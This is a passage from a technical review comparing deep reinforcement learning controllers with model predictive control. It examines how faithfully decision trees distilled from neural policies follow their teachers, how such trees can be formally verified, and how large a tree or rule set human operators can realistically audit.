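Deep RL is most likely to outperform MPC where a simulator takes little compute to run but is hard to use for planning. Reiter and colleagues note that MPC needs a model that suits its solver, and that problems become particularly hard when the model has sudden jumps, random behavior or many on-or-off choices. RL only has to run the simulator and record the results. The simulator should also cover nearly all the conditions the plant will operate in, since they rate RL as poor in situations unlike its training.

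Speed can be another reason to choose deep reinforcement learning over MPC. In the BOPTEST comparison, a trained network took 22 microseconds to choose an action, while MPC took about four seconds. That difference doesn't matter for a house with a decision every 15 minutes, but it would for equipment that has to react within milliseconds, or for a city with thousands of junctions whose signals affect one another. In the worst case, MPC's solving time grows exponentially with the number of on-or-off choices.

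RL may also perform better when the available model is badly wrong, as it did in Liu and colleagues' voltage-control study. An operator could instead remeasure the lines to correct the model, and the better choice depends on which is cheaper.

A shorter policy might achieve the same gains, as the decision trees on Ruddick's simulated grid nearly did. A fair comparison therefore has to include readable policies optimized as carefully as the deep reinforcement learning ones.

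### A trial that could settle it

The ideal experiment would run each controller in an identical building at the same time. A few sites allow this, though Khabbazi and colleagues call them nearly nonexistent. Langner, Kovačević and colleagues, in *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control*, used three identical buildings in Germany to compare MPC with fuzzy logic, which applies rules by degree, so that a room can count as "slightly cold". The controllers could also swap buildings every few weeks, in case one leaks more heat than the others.

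Comparisons with deep RL should include improved rule-based control. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* describes a useful design, with separate field tests of conventional control, a published set of better rules, and RL, all in one commercial test building in Tennessee. Adding a small decision tree and MPC with ordinary weather forecasts would cover most of the choices an owner has. Every controller would need the same sensors, forecasts and objective. The researchers should train several neural controllers and install one chosen at random, because installing the best would hide how unreliable the training is.

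The trial would have to be long. With 23 days of data for each controller, the Indiana experiment measured the difference in savings to within about 22 points. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so measuring the difference to within 5 points would take about 20 times as much data, or around 450 heating days per controller. Twenty houses could provide that in a month. Testing in identical buildings side by side would take fewer days because the buildings share weather.

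The larger the plant, the more precisely the advantage of deep reinforcement learning needs to be known. In a house that spends $1,000 a year on heating, a 5-percentage-point advantage saves $50 a year, which is less than an hour of an engineer's time costs at the rate Mulayim and colleagues give. In a cooling plant with a $1 million annual electricity bill, the same advantage saves $50,000 a year. A large plant would therefore be the better place to run the trial, and Google's experiment shows how to alternate controllers safely in one.

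## How closely a distilled controller follows its neural teacher

An operator who replaces a neural network with a decision tree gets the tree's performance, even if the network would have done better. Fidelity, the share of steps on which the tree chooses the same action as the network, is easy to measure but shows little about how much a disagreement affects performance. The tree's own return includes those effects. Both measures are averages, so they can hide what happens in rare dangerous states. If such a state occurs once in 1,000 steps, a tree that is wrong there every time loses only a tenth of a percentage point of fidelity.

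### High agreement and no reward

Bastani and colleagues, who introduced VIPER, constructed an example in which the more faithful student performs far worse. A controller starts at position 0 in a corridor numbered from −9 to 9 and has 30 steps. It earns 30 points for going down through a door at −8, slightly less, say 29.5, for reaching the right-hand end, and nothing for reaching the left-hand end. The teacher moves left to −8 and takes the door. One student always moves left, and another always moves right.

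| Student | Moves before the run ends | Moves that differ from the teacher's | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 10 | 9 | 29.5 |

The other 20 steps involve no decision and count as agreement. The left-moving student therefore disagrees in one step in 30, for a fidelity of 97%, and the right-moving student in nine, for a fidelity of 70%. (The paper's proof gives 29 in 30 for the right-moving student, an overcount that doesn't change the conclusion.)

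Most of the right-moving student's mistakes lose no points, because the teacher could still turn around and reach the door in time. Even from position 8, walking back and going through the door takes 17 moves, and 22 steps remain. The only exception is the step from 8 to 9, which loses half a point. The left-moving student makes only one mistake, at −8, where it walks past the door and loses all 30 points.

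VIPER's weights would not fix this ranking. They measure the harm of the worst possible action, and here that is trying to go down where there is no door, which ends the run with no reward. Every position from −8 to 8 therefore has the same weight, and the left-moving student still looks better because it makes one mistake and the other makes nine. A correct ranking has to use the harm of the action each student actually takes.

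*From Black Box to Executable Logic* applies the same idea to discounted returns, using

$$\text{return lost}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s\in D}d(s)\,A(s)$$

Here $D$ is the set of states in which student and teacher disagree, and $d(s)$ is the share of time the teacher spends in state $s$, with later visits discounted. $A(s)$ is the gain from taking the teacher's action once in state $s$ and then following the student. It is negative where the student's action is better.

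The paper tests this on a simulated task of fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. With fully trained teachers, the students disagreed with them in about 5% of states. The worst-case bound on the resulting loss in return was 994, but the students' return was actually 0.073 higher than the teachers'. In a version with half-trained teachers, the researchers edited each student and kept only the edits that raised its return. The average return rose from 0.60 to 0.81, while disagreement with the teacher rose from 29% to 32%.

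Fidelity is still informative when it is very low or very high. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, copies of a car-racing network were unusable when they agreed with it about 60% of the time or less, while trees with near-perfect agreement drove as well as the network. For soft trees on cart-pole, agreement measured on an evenly spaced grid of states had no obvious relation to the score. The researchers suspected this was because good controllers seldom visit many of those states.

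### Failures that averages miss

A distilled controller can also have a fault despite a perfect average return. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played a simplified version of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes, and the tree scored the maximum. A program that checks every possible starting position then found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The network did not fail in that case, although nobody could check whether it failed in others. The researchers found the faulty region of the tree, added one test at the top, and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

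Test runs alone could easily have missed this. Even 50 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of almost 6% at the 95% confidence level.

For larger systems, researchers can check the dangerous event separately in the student and the teacher. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* did this for simulated drones, whose trees agreed with the neural controllers 97.9% of the time. On a 200-step mission, the trees would choose a different action about four times per drone, and one could be enough for a crash. With seven drones, the researchers calculated a collision probability of at most about 0.41% from the trees, and simulation gave 0.38%. Across all the properties they checked, the two methods differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. That margin is larger than the collision probability itself, so it would not have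 been reassuring without the separate collision figures.

### A tree that outlasted its teacher on a power grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) reports a distilled controller that outperformed its neural teacher on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Each substation has two busbars, which are conductors that lines, generators and customers connect to. Moving a connection from one busbar to the other reroutes power and can relieve an overloaded line. The controller can choose among 219 such actions every five minutes.

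The teacher was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained with the RL algorithm PPO for 200,000 steps. Dmitruka and Freivalds sampled its actions only in states where some line carried more than 85% of its rated load, drawing three actions per state from the teacher's probabilities. They fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves and a forest of 100 much larger trees to these samples. They then tested every controller on 100 episodes not used in training, each lasting up to three weeks.

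| Controller | Agreement with the teacher's most probable action | Episodes lasting one week | Two weeks | Three weeks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 26 | 8 | 3 | 1,821 |
| Neural teacher | – | 72 | 53 | 37 | 4,530 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 85 | 72 | 59 | 5,584 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 85 | 72 | 59 | 5,581 |

The tree completed 22 more episodes than its teacher (95% interval about 8 to 36), a gap too large for the choice of episodes to explain. But the comparison used only one trained teacher, and another training run might have produced a better one. The forest agreed with the teacher much less often than the tree did but performed just as well, so fidelity again did not predict return.

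Dmitruka and Freivalds give three possible reasons for the students' advantage. First, the teacher was only partly trained and still chose actions at random, with about as much uncertainty as an even choice among four actions, whereas the trees always take the same action in the same state. Second, the training data came from stressed states, so the trees did not use their leaves on quiet periods. Third, the switch positions may contain a simple signal that trees can use easily.

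The study can't separate these reasons because it reports no test in which the teacher always took its most probable action. Such a test matters because removing the randomness from a half-trained network doesn't always help. In the key-and-door task, half-trained PPO teachers earned about 0.71 when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities, and about 0.24 when they always took the most probable action.

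A simpler rule might also have done as well as the tree. One leaf covers 89.6% of the recorded samples and always chooses the same configuration of one substation, so a controller that always commanded that configuration would have been an easy comparison.

A more demanding baseline would have been a greedy rule that simulates every action and picks the one that results in the lowest maximum line load. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) tested this rule on another version of the 14-substation grid, where it completed 99.7% of single days. If the days were independent, the rule would complete about 94% of three-week periods. This estimate is rough because that grid had different line limits and returned to its standard layout every night, but it suggests that a readable rule may outperform both the tree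 and its teacher.

The tree also showed two warning signs. In one episode, it briefly drove a line above 120% of its rating, but the episode still counted as a success because the simulator permits short overloads. The tree also relied on different inputs from its teacher. When the researchers shuffled the values of one input at a time, they found that the most important input for the teacher was the load on one particular line, while for the tree it was the busbar to which one element was connected.

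Operators may find rules about switch positions easy to discuss, but the same positions can occur with very different power flows. The positions may also reflect the teacher's earlier actions. A decision tree that uses them could repeat the teacher's usual sequence of actions without responding to the loads that made them necessary.

### Where students do worse

A student that agrees with its teacher about 78% of the time can also perform worse than the teacher. On a lunar-landing task in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, lists of simple rules agreed with their teachers about that often but scored 155 at best, compared with 221 for the teachers.

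*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* gives a broader picture. These are the results for six of its ten tasks, with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and the spread between runs after each score:

| Task | Tree | Neural teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 488 ± 59 | 500 ± 0 |
| Swimming robot | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −207 ± 212 | −174 ± 107 |
| Lunar landing | 233 ± 58 | 149 ± 34 |
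| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 5,023 ± 356 | 8,898 ± 124 |
| Walking robot | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 3,917 ± 401 |

The tree kept 56% of the teacher's return on the running robot and 46% on the walking robot. The policy for the swimming robot was easy to copy, but linear policies also scored about 365 on that robot, so it probably doesn't need a complicated policy. The tree's results often varied more than the teacher's. On cart-pole, the tree sometimes dropped the pole, which the teacher never did. The study had to set its own standard of success for the walking robot, a score of 1,500, and the tree met it despite losing more than half of the teacher's return.

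On most tasks, return fell slowly at first as the researchers removed leaves, then sharply. The pattern was less regular for lunar landing with continuous thrust. Cutting the tree from 1,024 leaves to 654 lowered its return from 90% of the teacher's to 83%. With further cuts, return dipped at 116 leaves and recovered at 32, as described earlier. The spread between runs at 116 leaves was larger than the average score, so an engineer should repeat the tests before using this curve to choose a tree size.

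*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also reports conversion losses, comparing the reward of a trained model with that of the small tree made from it. The losses were large on several tasks, especially the pendulum and lunar landing. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* avoids the conversion by using an ordinary tree throughout training. The method rounds each test to yes or no when the tree acts, but ignores the rounding when calculating how to improve the tree. A separate network estimates returns during training, and engineers can discard it afterward. The resulting trees had about 50 nodes on average and performed comparably to neural networks in most of the environments.

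### Why copies differ from their teachers

Suppose a teacher acts whenever $x+y>1$, where $x$ and $y$ are two measurements scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its decision boundary is a diagonal line. An ordinary decision tree tests one measurement at a time, so its boundaries can only be horizontal or vertical, and it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If all states are equally common, a staircase with $n$ equal steps disagrees with the teacher in $1/(4n)$ of them. Five steps give an error of 5%, and reducing it to 1% takes 25 steps.

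The number of regions a rule list must distinguish to follow a sloping boundary rises steeply with the number of measurements. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* shows that, with $d$ measurements, this number grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With six measurements, halving the error therefore takes about 32 times as many regions.

Engineers can avoid the staircase by giving the tree a suitable combination of measurements. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, did this for a version of cart-pole. They added the input

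$$\theta+K_d\,\dot\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle, $\dot\theta$ is how fast the angle is changing, and $K_d$ is a constant. A pole that leans to the right but is already swinging back needs less of a push, and a single test on this sum can take account of that. A tree of depth seven kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. Al-Tamari and Kadour report no tree without the extra input, so its contribution is unknown. The drone study did make such a comparison. Its trees reached 97.9% fidelity with 50 hand-designed features to choose from, and 78.2% with the 14 raw measurements. The reader then has to understand the features as well as the tree.

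Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree gives one fixed action, so the tree's output changes in steps. If a teacher holds a compressor at 47% and the nearest leaves give 40% and 60%, the tree may keep switching between them. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree similarly pushed the cart rapidly left and right where the network had made small, smooth corrections. They warn that this could cause severe wear in real machinery. The tree still earned the maximum return, because the task awards one point for every step the pole stays up and doesn't penalize switching. It is unclear how far the pole swung, because the paper reports about 0.5 radians in each direction but the task ends at about 0.21.

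Smoothing the output would reduce the switching but delay the controller's response. Another remedy is to put a linear formula in each leaf. In the cart-pole task, a stable controller brings the pole back to rest. Bastani and colleagues found that neither their neural network nor the tree copied from it was stable, although both had perfect scores. They then copied a classical controller into a tree with a single test and a linear formula in each of its two leaves, and proved that this tree was stable near the upright position.

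**Memory in the teacher.** A teacher may use past information that the student doesn't receive. If a neural controller keeps a compressor running for at least half an hour after each start, and the student receives only the current temperatures, the same readings will appear in the data with different actions. If the teacher runs the compressor in 60% of those cases, no student with only those readings can match it in more than 60% of them. In the drone study, the trees received two measures of recent history, but less than 5% of their tests used them, so memory mattered little there. These inputs also made the formal model larger, because it had to track each drone's last five actions.

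Random choices limit agreement in the same way. Dmitruka and Freivalds's data could contain three different actions for one state, and they suggest that this is why the forest copied the teacher less closely than the tree did. Labels can instead give weight to several good actions. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), neural students trained on such labels clearly beat students trained on a single action per state.

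A distilled controller can fail in states missing from its training data. In the lunar-landing experiment, rule lists trained only on the teacher's own flights crashed at every size, scoring between −467 and −240, even though longer lists agreed with the teacher more often. Using DAgger to collect data from the rule lists' own flights raised the best score to 155.

Continuous actions can make the problem worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a student's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that seem well behaved. An error that grows by 5% a step is more than 100 times as large after 96 steps. The same paper shows that sufficiently varied data from the teacher prevents this growth. To get this variety, Al-Tamari and Kadour added random noise to the teacher's pushes while recording it, so that the data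 included recoveries from near falls.

### What a fair test of a student must include

Researchers should test the student and teacher on the same unfamiliar episodes, with the same starting conditions and disturbances. If the teacher samples its actions at random, they should also test it when it always takes the most probable one. They should repeat the whole process with several teachers, because a student can look good by following a poor one. The comparison should include a simple rule and a decision tree trained directly to maximize return.

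Evaluations should report more than average return, because an operator also needs to know about the worst episodes, how far and for how long the controller exceeded each limit, and how often it switched equipment. For the grid tree, the overload above 120% was only an observation in one chart. Reporting these measures would have given operators a number to compare with the teacher's.

The test has to include faults, because they can change which controller is best. De Jong and colleagues trained a neural student to copy rule-based grid controllers, including the greedy rule and the N-1 rule, which prefers layouts that would survive the loss of any one line.

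| Controller | Days completed, all lines working | Days completed, random line failures |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 99.7% | 81.8% |
| N-1 rule, with the greedy rule during failures | 100% | 92.4% |
| Neural student | 96.3% | 86.3% |
| Student with simulation checks and the N-1 rule | 99.97% | 95.2% |

De Jong and colleagues' student, a neural network, did worse than the greedy rule on the intact grid but better when lines failed. Combining the student with simulation checks and the N-1 rule gave the best result under failures, in about a fiftieth of the computing time of the N-1 rule alone. A decision tree could use the same checks.

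Plants also change after a controller is installed. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* tested this by training students on one size of a key-and-door maze and running them on two others. Trees that used absolute positions, such as the robot's column, scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the original size and zero on the other two. Trees that used relations, such as the direction of the key, scored about as well as the teacher on all three. A logic program built on relations also transferred well, although it agreed with the teacher on only 91% of the original states, compared with 99% for the relational trees. The equivalent test for a power grid would be to add a line or rebuild a substation and then run the student without retraining it.

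## How large a tree or rule set operators can still check

An and colleagues' decision tree for a building in Tucson has 1,646 leaves. If the tree were perfectly balanced, a technician could explain any one setpoint by following at most 11 yes-or-no tests, because 11 tests can distinguish 2,048 leaves. An and colleagues didn't limit the tree's depth, so some paths are probably longer, but following one should still take only about a minute.

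Approving the controller means reading every rule. At a minute per rule, that takes 27 hours, or more than three working days, and retraining the tree could mean starting again. At the $1,000 a day that Mulayim and colleagues give for an engineer's time, one reading would cost about $3,400. The tree saved 71.8 kWh in January compared with the building's default rules, worth about $22 at 30 cents per kWh. Even if every month saved as much as January, one reading would cost about 13 years of savings. Few owners would pay for that, so an engineer would probably read a sample of the rules and approve the rest unread.

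### What the user studies tested

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) surveyed 69 students, data-mining experts and other IT specialists, 52 of whom completed all 98 questions. The questions were about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Most of the trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds.

| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
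|---|---|---|
| Classify one animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Say what would have to change to put an animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Find an unusual property within a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The last task is the closest to an audit because it requires looking over the whole tree. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong, even though no tree had more than 11 leaves. Experts answered correctly 89% of the time and students 64%, so inexperience explains some of the errors.

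When people answered a question about a tree, the depth of the leaf they had to reach affected their response time more than the tree's size did. When they rated the difficulty of whole trees, the number of leaves correlated most strongly with the average rating (0.97 across 11 trees, compared with 0.57 for depth). However, no tree was rated as high as "difficult" on average, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to large trees. The Tucson tree has about 150 times as many leaves as the largest one they tested.

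Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested rule sets of 2, 5 and 10 lines. They recruited 900 people online and kept the results of 367. Most of the others were excluded for failing the practice questions. The rules described the diets or medicines of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Correct answers took about one second longer for each extra line and about six seconds longer for each newly defined concept. Neither had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed and people took longer over harder rules.

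The participants had the most trouble with questions about whether an answer would change if one input changed. In the experiment on length, their odds of answering these questions correctly were about a quarter of their odds of correctly predicting a recommendation in the medical version, and less than a fifth in the food version. Plant operators also need to answer such questions, such as whether a heat pump would still be running if electricity were cheaper.

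Nobody knows whether the figure of one second per line holds beyond ten lines. If it did, answering one question from a list of 1,646 rules would take about half an hour. A tree avoids most of that work because each test rules out many leaves at once.

A policy's format can matter as well as its size. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared three formats in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, using business students with no experience of any of them. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favored decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case.

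In a more recent study, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), 50 participants worked out four actions from a tree that was copied from a neural controller and plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and trust, and presented the results as charts without an overall accuracy figure. Everyone used the same tree, so the study can't measure the effect of size. The printed tree has only three levels, but the researchers measured game performance with the full tree. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers computed by a neural network, none with a known meaning, so a participant can check whether feature 13 is at most 0.81 without learning anything about the ghosts or the maze. The questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree starts by testing feature 13, so the questions may belong to a different version of the tree.

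None of these studies tested plant operators, and none supports a definite size limit. The psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, which Lage and colleagues mention, doesn't set a limit either. People can consult a printed tree without memorizing it, and one remembered item can stand for a larger idea.

### Computers as substitutes for readers

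User studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used running time to estimate the effort of following one decision and program size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. Their roughly 40,000 distilled policies were linear policies, smaller neural networks, ordinary trees and trees that test weighted sums of inputs. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

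Every operation of each policy had to be written out in plain Python before it was measured, because policies of the same type ran on the same library code and otherwise seemed equally simple even when their sizes were very different. Even then, the two measures could rank trees and networks differently, and no type of policy gave the best balance of simplicity and return on every task.

There are good reasons to doubt that these measures reflect human effort. A computer multiplies two decimals almost as fast as it compares them, but a person takes much longer to multiply them than to compare them. Replacing "x3" with "room temperature" makes a program larger, yet participants in Piltaver and colleagues' study found trees with meaningful names clearly easier to understand. Defining a concept once and reusing its name can make a program smaller, but participants in Lage and colleagues' study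 took 8 to 13 seconds longer with named concepts than with rules that spelled everything out.

Kohler and colleagues defend the measures by showing that they agree with some earlier user studies, for instance in ranking trees as easier to follow than formulas. They did not check whether people take longer to work through programs that a computer runs more slowly. Their trees had at most 128 nodes, so the results provide little evidence about trees with thousands. Neither measure shows whether a reader would notice a fault.

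### Letting software check every leaf

Advocates of distillation can reply that nobody has to read every leaf if software can check them. An and colleagues' program, for example, corrected 88 faulty leaves in the Tucson tree. It checked only the setpoint in each leaf, but software can also check what the plant does next.

The tests on the path to a leaf become inequalities, such as "the room is at least 20.5 °C" and "the room is below 21.2 °C", which define the leaf's box of states. If the plant model is linear, then within each box the next state is a linear function of the current one. A solver can then search for a state that satisfies all the inequalities but breaks a requirement. If no such state exists, the requirement holds throughout the box.

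Take a tree with three leaves that runs a heat pump at full speed below 20.5 °C, at 40% from there to 21.2 °C, and not at all above that. Suppose the room temperature changes in each step according to

$$T'=T+0.5\,u-q$$

where $u$ is the compressor speed from 0 to 1 and $q$ is the heat loss, which varies between 0.1 and 0.5 °C per step. The requirement is that a room between 20 and 22 °C stays in that range.

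| Room now (°C) | Compressor speed | Room after one step (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 20.5 | 100% | 20.0 to 20.9 |
| 20.5 to 21.2 | 40% | 20.2 to 21.3 |
| 21.2 to 22 | 0% | 20.7 to 21.9 |

All three results lie within the range, so the room stays in it after one step, and so after any number of steps. Three calculations cover every possible starting temperature, which test runs can't do. If $q$ could reach 0.6 on a very cold night, the solver would find a counterexample at 20 °C, where the heat pump would run at full speed and the room would still cool to 19.9 °C.

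Some requirements can only be checked over several steps, which is harder because the controller may use a different leaf at each step. The Tucson tree has 1,646 cases to check for one step and up to 2.7 million for two, although many of the two-step combinations are impossible.

Bastani and colleagues used this method to find the fault in their tree for simplified Pong. Their solver checked whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. It also proved that a slightly longer paddle would fix the fault without changing the tree. Each check took about five seconds. For a cart-pole tree with a single test, the solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

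A solver can calculate how much the measurements can change before the controller changes its action, even without a model of the plant. This took less than three seconds per state for the 769-node tree that played the full version of Pong. For a neural network that played the same game, a 2017 tool designed for such networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on each of four states and hadn't finished a fifth after an hour. This check can show that small measurement errors won't change an action, but not that the action is a good one.

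*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* applied software checks to much larger trees. Five simulated drones had to reach three targets on a 20-by-20 grid without colliding, and each drone's tree had about 1,800 tests and a depth of 15. The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events, and checked it against 18 requirements. The trees met 16, including all five on safety. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. In one of the two failures, the drones reached all three targets in only 43.8% of missions, below the required 50%.

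At depth 20, the trees had about 4,200 tests. They agreed with the neural networks in 98.3% of decisions instead of 97.9% and met the same number of requirements, but the procedure was 71% slower. The complete check at depth 15 took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

The drone results are weaker than the proofs for Pong. PRISM calculated the collision risk for two drones at a time, with the other drones' behavior estimated from simulated missions. The researchers don't claim guaranteed limits on the risk. The figures are also based on drones starting at random positions spread evenly over the grid, so they don't cover missions where all five start close together.

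### What software checks miss

A solver checks only the requirements that someone has written down. The steel-rolling program described earlier met its safety requirements and still got stuck, because nobody had required it to finish. Kohler and colleagues say that finding questions that cover every risk is an open problem. Their 500 random questions per task were enough to compare how long networks of different sizes take to verify, but not to show that any of them is safe.

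Reading only the dangerous parts of a tree has the same weakness. The drone study proposes that auditors extract the 8 to 15 tests that lead to collision-prone leaves, less than 1% of a tree with 1,800 tests, but the auditors must already know which leaves those are.

A proof about a student also says little about its teacher. The drone study gives the bound

$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+H\varepsilon$$

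where $p$ is the probability of an accident, $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network disagree. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the network's accident probability is at most 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee that the networks also stay below the 1% limit, the trees could disagree with them only about once in 29,000 decisions.

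The researchers therefore tested the networks in 10,000 simulated missions and found collisions in 0.2% of them. The difference between tree and network doesn't matter if the trees fly the drones, but an operator who verifies the trees and still flies with the networks has only the simulations as evidence of the networks' safety.

Software can still help people decide what to read. For instance, it could list the places in the tree where a slightly colder room leads to less heating, or the leaves that no recorded day has reached. An engineer could read 50 such leaves in an hour and might find faults that no written requirement covers.

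### Making policies smaller

If both leaves below a test choose the same setpoint, removing the test makes the tree smaller without changing its decisions. Stopping the tree's growth earlier may also make it smaller without hurting performance. In Tucson, a tree with at most 100 leaves would have performed about as well, and an engineer could read it in under two hours.

Other reductions in size change the controller's behavior. Limiting the drones' trees to depth 10 instead of 15 raised their disagreement with the networks from 2.1% to 8.8%. Pruning can also lower the return, as it did for the lunar-landing trees.

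Designers can also shorten a tree by giving it better inputs, such as the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, a new concept added about as much reading time as six extra lines, so a new input might have to replace at least six rules before it saves the reader any time. Engineers would take less time to understand an input they already use.

Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common cases near the top of a tree. The average number of tests per decision is

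$$\sum_l w_l d_l$$

where $w_l$ is the share of decisions that end at leaf $l$ and $d_l$ is its depth. If four leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3 handle 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% of decisions, the average is 1.4 tests, compared with 2 for a balanced tree. This makes daily use easier without reducing the number of leaves to audit. It also gives rare cases the longest paths, and in a plant these may include the emergencies. Piltaver and colleagues' formula allows for this, since a designer can give important leaves more weight and so favor trees that keep them near the top.

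### An experiment that could set a limit

To find a size limit, researchers would have to test the people who approve and operate controllers. They could build trees with 8, 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 leaves for the same heating plant and insert faults in each. Some faults, such as a setpoint that is too low, should be visible in a single leaf. Others should be omissions, such as a missing test of the outdoor temperature.

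Each engineer would get a fixed time per tree, perhaps two hours, and would see the tree sizes in a different order so that practice doesn't favor any one size. The researchers would count the faults found and the false alarms, and log which leaves each engineer opened to find the size at which people stop reading the whole tree. Shift operators would instead predict the controller's next action and say what would change it.

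Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. One would get the tree, a solver and a list of suspicious leaves. The other would get the neural network and its test results, to show how many faults people find without a readable policy.

Measuring a detection rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes around 140 independent attempts to find a fault at each tree size. If every tree contained ten faults, 14 engineers could make 140 attempts, but a study would need more engineers in practice because each engineer's results are correlated. The largest tree engineers could check reliably would depend on the time allowed and the kind of plant. If engineers found 90% of the faults in trees with 128 leaves but only half in trees with 512, a regulator could accept manual review for the smaller trees and require software checks for the larger ones.
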